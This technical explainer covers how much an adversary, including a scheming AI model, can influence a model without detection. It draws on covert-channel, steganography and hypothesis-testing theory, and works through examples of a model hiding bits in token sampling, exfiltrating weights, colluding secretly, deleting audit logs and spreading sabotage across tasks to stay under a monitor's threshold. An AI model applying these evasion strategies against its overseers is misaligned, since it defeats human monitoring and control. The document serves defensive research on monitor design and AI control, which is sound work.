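# How Much an Adversary Can Influence an AI Model Without Being Detected

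## The adversary, the model and the monitor

Undetectable influence on an AI model is any steering of the model or its outputs that a monitor cannot distinguish from the model's normal behaviour. The adversary may be an outsider, a compromised server or the model itself. The monitor may be a person, a program or a combination of these. The adversary wants both to have influence and to avoid detection, but most ways of increasing its influence also make detection easier. How much influence it can have at a given risk of detection is a mathematical question, and information theory and cryptography had partial answers decades before language models existed.

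### The prisoners and the bill

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem in a 1984 paper. Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through couriers who work for the warden. The warden allows the letters on condition that he can read them all and finds them innocuous. He also hopes to pass off a forged or altered letter as genuine. The prisoners expect this, so they want a way to authenticate the letters they receive. They also want to use the letters to plan an escape without the warden noticing.

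A follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), traced the idea to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban. In these schemes, the "host" to the communication channel must be able to decrypt every message, to confirm that it contains only what the parties agreed, but must not be able to forge one. If the transmitter secretly holds two encryption keys, and the ciphertexts from both decrypt to the same message, the host will find the expected message whichever key was used. A receiver who knows both keys can work out which one the transmitter used, so the choice of key carries one bit.

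Hiding a bit makes forgery easier. If a valid message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeroes, a forger who submits a random ciphertext passes the check about once in 65,536 attempts. With two valid ciphertexts for every message, the forger succeeds about once in 32,768 attempts. In general, if r bits protect against forgery, a cheat can convert l of them into hidden bits, leaving r − l for protection.

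A decade earlier, Lampson (1973) described a version of this problem for programs in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The customer can stop the program from sending its owner messages or writing files the owner can read. But the owner has to see the bill, and if the program sets the amount, it can encode the customer's data in it. If the bill may be any whole number of cents from $10.00 to $10.99, it has 100 possible values and can convey log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the bill must be a multiple of ten cents, it has only ten possible values and can convey about 3.3 bits. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill leaks "a few bits or tens of bits".

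Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel, because the system needs it, and kept the word "covert" for paths that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine. The term "hidden channel" covers both uses. His complete remedy for either was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill from the owner's published prices, and the owner accepts or refuses the job. Machine load is harder to control, because the operating system would have to slow the program down, or add pointless disk accesses, until the load matched what the customer had specified. Since that can waste machine resources, Lampson offered a less wasteful alternative to customers who can tolerate some leakage, which was to put a bound on how much the channel can carry.

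In both stories, the sender and receiver cooperate. In *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, Hélouët and Roumy (2011) distinguish a covert channel from an ordinary leak by this cooperation. The two corrupt users know the system well and have agreed on a code in advance, whereas an eavesdropper who infers a secret from a leaky system has no help from inside.

### The same roles around an AI model

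The closest match to Lampson's service is a compromised server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the machine that runs a language model and wants to smuggle out its weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model. The server is the sender, and the receiver is an outside accomplice who looks like any other customer and may choose the prompts. The monitor is a separate trusted machine that reruns a random sample of the logged requests and compares the answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) points out that the owner can watch this channel and slow it down but cannot close it, because the server must return text to its clients.

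An adversary can also tamper with the model earlier, through its training or its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers a model that does well on the bank's test data, but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, and it can sell this service to applicants. Here the firm is the sender, the model carries the planted flaw, and whoever later uses the key takes the receiver's role. The bank is the monitor, like the warden, but it has a model to inspect instead of letters.

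In *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), the adversary sits between a decision-making agent and the agent's view of the world. It falsifies the agent's observations but leaves the agent itself unchanged. The prisoners' problem fits this setting less well, because the receiver isn't cooperating with the adversary. The agent is the receiver, the victim and the monitor, and it has to judge from its own record of observations and actions whether someone is falsifying what it observes.

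Two models talking to each other fit the prisoners' problem almost exactly. The models are the sender and receiver, and a human or a program reads their messages. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines secret collusion as agents coordinating against the system designer's rules through hidden channels that look like innocuous communication. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes growing use of workflows with several AI agents, and lists undesirable collusion among the risks.

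Motwani and colleagues also separate monitors by whether they may intervene. A passive monitor only observes, even if it can see inside the models as well as read their messages. An active monitor can inject messages or change a model's internal state. Wartime postal censors in the United States were active monitors because they rephrased telegrams in case the exact wording was a signal. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

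In this last setting, the model itself is the adversary. Measures designed for this case are called AI control, and they are meant to keep the use of a model safe even if the model works against its operators. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a call for research proposals from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives two examples: restricting what a model can do and having other models oversee it.

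### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws a token at random. In one common method, it takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudorandom generator, adds up the tokens' probabilities in order, and picks the first token where the running total exceeds that number. The generator starts from a seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities always give the same token.

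Suppose a model has written "She ordered a cup of" and, at temperature 1, gives "coffee" a probability of 1/2 and "tea" and "cocoa" 1/4 each. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how unpredictable the next word is. Here it is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Hélouët and Roumy explain entropy as roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone needs to find out the result. In this example the average is exactly 1.5, because half the time "Is it coffee?" is enough, and the other half "Is it tea?" is also needed. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the entropy falls to 1.25 bits. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "coffee" approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero.

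An adversary can hide a message in this randomness. An honest model could write any of the three words, so someone who controls the draw can use a secret message to choose among them, and the sentence will still look fine. But the owner of the model can compute the same probabilities, and from them the limit on how much the adversary can hide. Rinberg and colleagues rely on a theorem that a hidden message can carry no more information than the entropy of the text that contains it. In the cup of coffee example, that limit is 1.5 bits on average, however clever the code.

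Most positions in real text offer far less. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the open model Qwen3-8B produced while reasoning about competition mathematics at temperature 1. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is just under one bit if the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual in this field. The high-entropy tokens tended to be words where the argument could change direction, such as "however", "since" or "suppose", while the low-entropy ones mostly finished a word or formula already under way. These results cover one model on one kind of task, and conversational or literary text may well leave more room.

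An owner who records the seed can leave an attacker even less randomness to hide in. The seed determines the token at each position, so a trusted machine can replay the request and look for differences. In practice, replays sometimes differ even without an attack, because computers round their sums and graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens failed to match on four open models, enough for 41% to 87% of responses to contain at least one mismatch. A monitor that raised the alarm at every mismatch would therefore be useless. However, the mismatches that occur without an attack cluster where two tokens nearly tied in the draw. In the closest ties, 10% to 40% of tokens mismatched, compared with under 0.1% where one token won clearly. An attacker who does not know the seed cannot aim for the near-ties,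 so the attacker's changes are easier to tell apart from ordinary mismatches.

Entropy limits how much information a sender can put into a channel, and capacity is the most that can reliably reach the receiver despite noise. Formally, capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of using the channel can achieve, where mutual information is the drop in the receiver's uncertainty about the message once the output arrives. A channel that flips 11% of the bits at random has a capacity of half a bit per use, and one that flips half of them has a capacity of zero. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies mutual information to data leaving an AI agent and notes that estimates based on the receiver's accuracy come out slightly above zero even when the channel carries no information, because a finite run of guesses is rarely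 right exactly half the time.

A shared key is a set of random bits that the sender and receiver know but the monitor does not. Simmons's pair of encryption keys and the backdoor key to the bank's model both serve as shared keys.

### Measuring influence

Influence can mean added harm, hidden bits or control over chosen inputs. A limit on one does not necessarily limit the others.

Added harm is the victim's average loss. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that sees which of two situations it is in, picks an action and, without interference, earns an expected reward of 1. The first situation occurs a third of the time and the second two thirds. An adversary that always misreports the situation reduces the reward to 0, but the agent then sees the first situation twice as often as it should. If the adversary always misreports the first situation but misreports the second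 only half the time, the agent sees both at their usual rates and can't detect the attack. The agent still earns 1/6, so avoiding detection reduces the harm from 1 to 5/6.

Counting hidden bits is a useful measure when the adversary wants to steal a lot of data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of their four models, in which the adversary knew the seed and used only near-ties. It hid 0.0304 bits per token, and their monitor did not catch it within 250 responses. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 260 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about 8,400 tokens, or around thirty responses of the average length in their tests. Reducing capacity, as Lampson advised, therefore protects the weights quite well but does hardly anything to protect the key. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement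 Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that capping leaked bits does not cap harm, since even one bit may reveal whether a person is likely to default on a loan.

The backdoored loan model scores close to zero on both counts in the bank's ordinary business. Doctored applications almost never arise by accident, so average performance does not suffer, and no data has to leave the bank. Yet the holder of the key can get any decision on any application by making a tiny change to it. An average over typical cases will miss this control over chosen inputs.

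### What makes a limit fundamental

The failure of one monitor usually does not establish a general limit. A filter that flags oddly worded text will miss a hidden message in natural-sounding text, but someone may then build a better filter. A limit is fundamental if it holds however ingenious one side is. Some fundamental limits apply to every monitor. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls a monitor "blind" to a hidden message if every possible detector raises the alarm exactly as often when the message is absent as when it is present. Other limits apply to every adversary, such as the entropy ceiling on hidden bits. UK AISI's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls for proofs that some protocols work and proofs that some kinds of detection are impossible.

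Results that cover every monitor or every attacker hold only under stated assumptions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* includes an encoding that nobody can detect as long as the outputs follow one particular distribution, but the guarantee does not extend to all others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no monitor with realistic computing power can detect their backdoors, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem. The bounds of Rinberg and colleagues require an honest checking machine, logs that nobody can secretly alter and an unpredictable choice of which answers to recheck. They also require that the attacker has no side channel, such as the timing of the answers. That last assumption may be the hardest to guarantee. Lampson described a program that signals through its effect on the machine's speed, which works however faint the effect is. He doubted that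 anyone could rigorously list every such path in a system of even moderate complexity.

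## What it means to be undetectable

To detect an adversary, a monitor uses its observations to choose between two hypotheses. Either nobody is interfering and the observations come from the reference distribution P, or an adversary is interfering and they come from another distribution, Q.

Suppose an operator gives a model a long series of routine tasks. Without interference, the model fails each task independently with probability 1%. An adversary sabotages a few more, raising the failure rate to 1.1%. A monitor knows both rates but sees only which tasks failed.

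### False alarms and misses

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can raise the alarm when there is no adversary (a false alarm, with probability α) or stay silent when there is one (a miss, with probability β). It can make α zero by never raising the alarm, or β zero by always raising it, but keeping both low is difficult.

However complicated a monitor is, it amounts to a set A of possible records that trigger the alarm. (A monitor that also tosses coins does no better.) The false-alarm probability α is then P(A), and the miss probability β is 1 − Q(A), so

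α + β = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

Total variation, TV(P,Q), is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A, which equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all records x. So for every monitor, α + β is at least 1 − TV(P,Q). Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) prove this and show that a test reaches the bound if it raises the alarm whenever the record is at least as likely under Q as under P. The bound covers all tests, even those that no real computer could run in time.

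After a single task, the monitor's best test is to raise the alarm if the task failed. The false-alarm rate α is then 1% and the miss rate β is 98.9%, so α + β is 0.999, barely better than the 1 that guessing gives. After 10,000 tasks, an honest model will have failed about 100 and a sabotaged one about 110, but either count typically varies by about 10 by chance. The best test is now to raise the alarm at 105 or more failures. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 32% and misses about 30% of attacks, so α + β is about 0.62 and the total variation is about 0.38.

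If P and Q are the same distribution, α + β is exactly 1 for every test, but the individual values depend on how often the monitor raises the alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both equal one half, which is true only of a monitor that tosses a fair coin. A monitor that raises the alarm at random 5% of the time has α = 5% and β = 95%, and is equally useless. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, therefore define stealth through the sum, and prove that a detector beats random guessing only if its two error probabilities add up to less than 1. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (2015) scores a test from 0 to 1 by how much its verdicts differ between the two hypotheses. The score is 0 exactly when α + β = 1.

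### Evidence that adds up

Total variation is awkward to work with over a long record, because it does not add up. Each task in the example contributes 0.001, and 10,000 times that is 10, although total variation can't exceed 1. KL divergence does add up:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x))

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures the evidence that an observation x gives for an attack. A failed task is 1.1 times as likely under sabotage, so it adds ln 1.1, or about 0.0953. A successful task is slightly less likely under sabotage, so it subtracts about 0.00101. A monitor can keep a running total and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks.

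KL divergence is the average of this evidence when the adversary is active. For one task it is 0.011 × 0.0953 − 0.989 × 0.00101, or about 0.00005 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

When tasks are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each task's record. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the average of that sum is found by adding the averages for each task. So 10,000 tasks yield about 0.5 nats of evidence on average, 10,000 times as much as one task.

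When observations depend on each other, the evidence still adds up, but each term must be the divergence of the next observation given all earlier ones. An adversary can be detected through this dependence alone. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) studies attackers who replace the commands sent to a machine. It splits the divergence into two parts, one for how far each reading's distribution is from its usual one and one for how much the readings reveal about each other. If the sabotaged tasks in the example always failed or succeeded in pairs, with the failure rate still at 1%, each task would look normal by itself. Yet every pair would contribute 0.056 nats, for a total of 280 nats over 10,000 tasks.

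Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence, in nats, into a cap on total variation:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D/2)

At 0.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation at 0.5, so no monitor can get α + β below 0.5. The best monitor gets 0.62. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's cap is greater than 1 and tells us nothing, because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), gives a cap that is always below 1. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) states both inequalities for n independent observations, with nD in place of D. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's cap is tighter up to 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber's is tighter beyond that. In the example, the divergence reaches 1.594 nats after about 33,000 tasks.

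| Tasks | KL divergence (nats) | Cap on total variation | Actual total variation | Lowest α + β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.996 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 0.000001 |

KL divergence is not symmetric. For 10,000 tasks, D(P‖Q), which averages over honest behaviour, is 0.47 nats, and D(Q‖P) is 0.49. Pinsker's inequality holds for both. *Optimal Probabilistic Constellation Shaping for Covert Communications* (2022) points out that a sender can stay hidden by keeping either one below 2ε², where ε is the total variation it will allow, but that the two constraints are not the same. They are nearly equivalent when the adversary slightly changes how often common events occur, but differ more when it does something an honest model would hardly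 ever do.

### Cachin's definition

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, used KL divergence to define security for steganography, the practice of hiding messages so that nobody suspects they exist. A sender either transmits ordinary messages, with distribution P, or messages with hidden content, with distribution Q. The monitor knows both distributions and the hiding method, but not the shared key. The system is ε-secure against a passive monitor if

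D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

with ε in bits. If ε is 0, the two distributions are equal and the system is perfectly secure.

To get from the definition to error rates, Cachin uses the fact that processing data cannot increase the divergence. An alarm is a very crude form of processing, since it reduces the whole record to yes or no. The divergence between the alarm's behaviour under P and under Q is therefore also at most ε:

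α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε

If the monitor may never accuse an innocent sender, α is 0 and the left side becomes log₂(1/β). The miss probability β is then at least 2^(−ε). With a budget of one bit, the sender has at least a 50% chance of escaping detection, and with a tenth of a bit, at least a 93% chance. Cachin suggests that outside rules might impose this restriction on the monitor to protect innocent users.

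In the sabotage example, D(P‖Q) over 10,000 tasks is 0.68 bits, so a monitor with no false alarms must miss at least 62% of attacks. In fact it misses all of them, because an honest model could fail any number of tasks by bad luck, so any alarm could be false.

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of up to 1% does a little better. By Cachin's inequality, it can catch at most 41% of attacks, and exchanging P and Q in the inequality lowers this bound to 22%. The best such monitor, which raises the alarm at 125 or more failures, catches about 8%. The bounds describe the worst case for the adversary, and actual monitors often catch considerably fewer attacks.

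The definition assumes that P describes what the monitor would accept as normal. Cachin notes that a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a key of random bits as long as the message, is perfectly secure under the definition if ordinary messages are uniformly random bits. But real letters do not look like random bits, so a warden would notice and stop the exchange, even though the mathematics is correct.

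P also depends on what else the monitor knows. Cachin allows for outside events, such as the news or the weather, that affect what people would normally write, and compares P and Q with those events held fixed. The same applies to AI models. Suppose half the tasks in the example are in a programming language where the model normally fails 0.5% of the time, and half are in one where it fails 1.5%. An adversary that swapped the two rates would leave the overall rate at 1%. A monitor that only counted failures could never detect the swap, but one that also recorded each task's language would gather about 55 nats of evidence in 10,000 tasks.

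### A budget for the whole period or for each step

When the sender repeats the same independent experiment n times, Cachin divides the divergence by n and calls the system ε-secure if the average per repetition is at most ε. This removes the definition's limit on total divergence over the whole period. An adversary limited to 0.5 nats in total has to become more careful the longer it operates, whereas one limited to 0.00005 nats per task can carry on as before while the evidence against it accumulates.

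Control theorists have used both versions under the name ε-stealthiness. Bai and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector can keep its miss probability below a fixed level while its false-alarm probability shrinks exponentially at a rate faster than ε per step. For steady attacks, this is equivalent to a limit on D(Q‖P) per step. They took the idea from the Chernoff–Stein lemma, in which KL divergence is the rate at which the best test's errors shrink in the long run.

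Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, call an attack ε-stealthy only if, at every point in time, no detector's chance of catching it exceeds that detector's false-alarm rate by more than ε. An attack meets this definition if its total divergence never exceeds ln(1/(1 − ε²)), a bound obtained by solving the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for the divergence. They object to limiting only the divergence per step, because the total can then grow in proportion to time, so that the attack "will be detected" eventually.

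The sabotage example stays within a limit of 0.00005 nats at every step. Yet after a million tasks the monitor has about 49 nats of evidence, and both its error rates are below one in a million. Khazraei and Pajic's definition with ε = 0.1 limits the total to about 0.01 nats, which guarantees undetectability for only about 200 tasks. Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound at this scale and extends the guarantee to about 400. To stay within half a nat over a million tasks, the adversary would have to cut the failure rate from 1.1% to about 1.01%.

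Long-run rates are a poor guide to how soon detection comes. According to *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024), asymptotic results give no concrete guarantee for a finite number of observations. In the example, extrapolating from the rate in Stein's lemma implies that the monitor misses under 1% of attacks after 100,000 tasks, but with false alarms held to 1%, it actually misses about 22%.

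Growing divergence does not always lead to detection. Khazraei and Pajic wrote cautiously in 2022 that an attack within a per-step limit "may be detected". If the evidence is steady and independent, as with task failures, the attack will eventually be detected. But an adversary could toss a coin at the start and attack only if it comes up heads. D(Q‖P) would still grow without limit, because evidence would keep accumulating in the runs with an attack. The total variation could never exceed one half, because half the runs would contain no attack.

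In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) limit a radio transmitter to a divergence of δ nats over the entire transmission. If it uses the channel n times, the average divergence per use can be at most δ/n. They point out that the sender can't keep repeating a code that meets this limit, because each repetition makes detection more likely.

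Whether a budget is total also depends on how long the monitor keeps its data. Franzmeyer and colleagues limit the divergence over one whole episode of an agent's activity. If the agent combines its observations from 100 independent episodes, it can use 100 times that divergence to detect the adversary. An adversary that doesn't know how long the monitor keeps data therefore can't know its total budget.

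### When attacks are rare

Adding the false alarm rate α and the miss rate β treats the two errors as equally important. This is reasonable when an attack is as likely as not, and the best monitor's overall chance of error is then (1 − TV)/2. Wang and colleagues call the assumption of equal odds "clearly unrealistic in practice".

Suppose an operator runs a million copies of the model through 10,000 tasks each, and an adversary sabotages one copy in a thousand. The test that raises the alarm at 105 failures catches about 700 of the 1,000 sabotaged copies, but it also flags about 320,000 unsabotaged ones, so only about one alarm in 460 is genuine. With the threshold at 125 failures, the test catches about 84 sabotaged copies and flags 8,500 unsabotaged ones, so about one alarm in 100 is genuine.

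*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) gives the test that makes the fewest errors when the hypotheses aren't equally likely. The test multiplies the likelihood of the record under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's prior probability and picks the hypothesis with the larger product. Here, the monitor raises the alarm only at 177 failures or more, which practically never happens even under sabotage. It is therefore right 99.9% of the time by reporting no sabotage in practically every case.

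The bound on α + β holds whatever the odds of sabotage, but the odds affect how much evidence a useful alarm needs. Moving from odds of 1 to 999 to even odds takes ln 999, or 6.9 nats. At 0.00005 nats per task, a sabotaged copy produces that much evidence, on average, after about 140,000 tasks. Someone who knew only that α + β is 0.62 might think the detector was fairly good, but an operator who had to investigate every alarm would probably switch it off.

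### When nobody knows the reference exactly

So far the monitor has known that an honest model fails exactly 1% of the time. *Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 years of research, notes that nobody knows the true statistical model of digital images or sound perfectly. Imitating P exactly requires knowing it, so this is a weakness for someone hiding a message. The review concludes that all practical schemes for hiding messages in such media are imperfect. KL divergence still bounds how well any detector the monitor builds can perform.

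But the monitor has the same problem, and in the sabotage example this puts the monitor at a disadvantage. If it has to estimate the honest failure rate from 10,000 earlier tasks, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the effect it has to detect. Comparing the two batches, instead of testing against a known failure rate, reduces the monitor's advantage, 1 − α − β, from 0.38 to roughly 0.27.

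More data solves that problem only if the honest rate stays constant. If it drifts between 0.9% and 1.1% as users bring different kinds of work, an honest model might also produce a steady 1.1%. The failure count alone will then never settle the question, even after a million tasks. The growing evidence in the table comes from comparing two fixed distributions, but P is not fixed when an operator keeps updating the model or changing the prompts.

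The monitor may not know Q either, and Khazraei and Pajic treat it as unknown because the attacker chooses it. This hardly matters when the monitor is counting failures, since a high count is the best sign of any increase. In richer data, a test designed for one attack can miss another. Total variation describes a monitor that knows exactly which attack to look for, so an adversary that stays within the bound is safe from every monitor, while one that exceeds it may still escape a particular monitor.

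### Events that never happen by accident

Some actions have probability zero under P. For example, an honest model with no reason to touch its audit log might never delete it. If there is any chance that the adversary would delete it, D(Q‖P) is infinite, because the formula divides by zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that a sender who wants to stay hidden should never use a signal that could produce an output that would be impossible without that signal.

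Infinite divergence does not guarantee detection. Suppose the adversary deletes the log with probability 1 in 10,000 on each task and otherwise behaves honestly. Over 10,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that it never deletes the log and so leaves no trace. A monitor that raises the alarm only when it sees a deletion therefore has no false alarms and a miss probability of 37%. D(P‖Q), the direction Cachin uses, is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, and 2^(−1.44) is also 37%, so Cachin's bound is exact in this case.

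The choice of direction therefore determines which adversaries count as undetectable. A limit on D(Q‖P) rules out any adversary with even a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something an honest model could never do. Under Cachin's definition with a budget of one bit, an adversary can do something blatant half the time if it behaves exactly like an honest model the other half. Total variation gives more sensible values, one in a billion in the first case and one half in the second.

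This assumes that the event is impossible for an honest model. If an honest model deletes its log once in a million tasks, perhaps because of a bug, D(Q‖P) over 10,000 tasks falls from infinity to 3.6 nats. The alarm then has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and if attacks are rare, most alarms may be false.

Khazraei and Pajic describe a system with no noise, where in theory any change to a sensor reading, however small, reveals the attacker. Replaying a language model's output from a recorded seed would come close to this if every computer rounded its sums identically. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found a few mismatches even on honest machines, so a mismatch is statistical evidence of tampering rather than proof.

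## How much harm fits under a limit on detection

Total variation limits how well any monitor can detect an adversary, and it also limits how much harm the adversary can add. The second limit needs two assumptions: the monitor's record shows the harm, and the harm in one episode lies between 0 and some maximum H. An episode is whatever the record covers, from a single task to a year of work. The adversary can then raise the expected harm by at most

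H × TV(P,Q)

The proof considers a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the harm exceeds some level t. Like any monitor, it is at most TV(P,Q) more likely to flag the adversary than an honest model, where the difference is in absolute probability. So the adversary can raise the probability that the harm exceeds t by at most TV(P,Q). Expected harm is the integral of these probabilities over t from 0 to H, so the adversary can raise it by at most H · TV(P,Q).

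Suppose an AI agent that handles payments can lose at most $1 million in a week, and loses nothing when honest. An adversary that keeps the agent's behavior within a total variation distance of 0.2 from honest behavior can add at most $200,000 to the expected loss. It reaches that limit by making the agent lose the full $1 million with probability 20% and behave honestly otherwise.

### Sabotage spread over many tasks

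In the sabotage example, an honest model fails 1% of its tasks, and harm is the number of failures. Suppose the adversary has a detection budget of K = 0.08 nats for the whole period, measured as D(Q‖P). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is then at most 0.2, so the basic bound allows up to 2,000 extra failures in 10,000 tasks, although the true limit is about 4.

The basic bound is so loose because it ignores how rarely an honest model fails. Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, prove a sharper inequality that takes the variance into account. Let f be any quantity with variance Var(f) under honest behaviour, and let S be the distance between its lowest and highest values. The adversary can then raise the average of f by at most

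√(2 Var(f) D(Q‖P)) + (2/3) S D(Q‖P)

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives the same inequality with 1/3 in place of 2/3.

For a single task, let f be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. With an honest failure rate p, the variance is p(1−p) and S is 1. An adversary that spends Kᵢ nats of its budget on task i can raise the probability of failure there by at most √(2p(1−p)Kᵢ) + Kᵢ/3. The sum over n tasks is largest when the adversary spends the budget evenly, K/n on each, which gives a limit of

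√(2Knp(1−p)) + K/3

extra failures. The second term is below 0.03 here. The first is 4.0 for 10,000 tasks and 40 for a million. The limit holds even if the adversary decides when to fail in the light of everything that has happened so far, as long as the honest failures are independent of one another. An adversary can get very close to it by raising the failure rate from 1% to 1.04% over 10,000 tasks, or to 1.004% over a million.

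The square root comes from chance variation in the number of honest failures. This number typically varies by √(np(1−p)), which is about 10 in 10,000 tasks and 100 in a million. The adversary can add failures equal to √(2K) times that variation, or 0.4 times with this budget. With a hundred times as many tasks, the adversary can therefore do only ten times as much sabotage.

An adversary with a KL budget gains nothing by causing a long burst of failures with small probability. An honest model is so unlikely to fail 10,000 tasks in a row that such a run would give the monitor about 46,000 nats of evidence. To keep the average evidence at 0.08 nats, the adversary would have to cause the run with a probability of less than two in a million, which adds about 0.02 expected failures.

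However, an adversary that cares only about its chance of getting caught has no reason to limit KL divergence. It can fail all the tasks with probability 20% and otherwise behave honestly on all of them. The total variation is still 0.2, but the expected number of extra failures is 1,980, nearly all that the basic bound allows. The figure of 4 failures therefore depends on whether the adversary limits KL divergence or only its chance of getting caught. To limit the harm from this strategy, a monitor has to act while the tasks are running. If it halts the model after ten failures in a row, the strategy yields only about 2 expected failures, and an honest model would almost never trigger the halt.

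The same issue comes up if an honest model never fails, because any failure then reveals the adversary and D(Q‖P) is infinite. The limit therefore has to be on the probability of detection. Suppose the adversary accepts a 20% chance of detection. If it makes each task fail independently with the same small probability, the expected number of failures is 0.2 for one task, 0.221 for ten, and never more than −ln 0.8, or about 0.223. But if it has a 20% chance of failing every task and otherwise fails none, the expected number is 0.2n, or 200,000 in a million tasks. A monitor that halts the model at the first failure reduces this to 0.2, whichever strategy the adversary uses. By comparison, when the honest failure rate was 1%, an adversary with a KL budget of 0.08 nats could add 40 failures in a million tasks, so lowering the honest failure rate also helps defend against the adversary.

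### When very large harms are possible

The basic bound is useless if H is infinite or enormous. A limit on total variation alone then allows a 1% chance of an arbitrarily large loss. A limit on KL divergence can still help, because making an event more likely requires more divergence the rarer the event is under honest behaviour. Whether it helps enough depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger.

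Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this question for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. RLHF favours answers that score well on a learned measure of quality, called the reward, and usually penalises KL divergence from the original model. Developers hope this penalty will stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward. The paper's first two theorems hold for the distribution of any numerical quantity, so they can be applied to harm instead of reward.

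A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) as x grows. The first theorem is that if an outcome is heavy-tailed under the reference behaviour, an adversary can make its mean arbitrarily large while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. The second theorem is that if the outcome is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the rise in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

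To prove the first theorem, Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes on the same side of the threshold. Each outcome above the threshold is worth more than t, so the change adds at least about c to the mean. The divergence is roughly c/t multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which the adversary has raised the probability of those outcomes. Because the tail is heavy, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows, however large c is.

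Suppose that when a trading program is honest, the probability that it loses more than x thousand dollars in a month is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. Its average loss is $1,500. An adversary wants to add $10,000 to that average, and can do so in any of these ways:

| Losses made more likely | Honest probability | Probability with the adversary | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 150 | 0.098 |
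| Above $10 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,500 | 0.013 |
| Above $1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 150,000 | 0.0002 |
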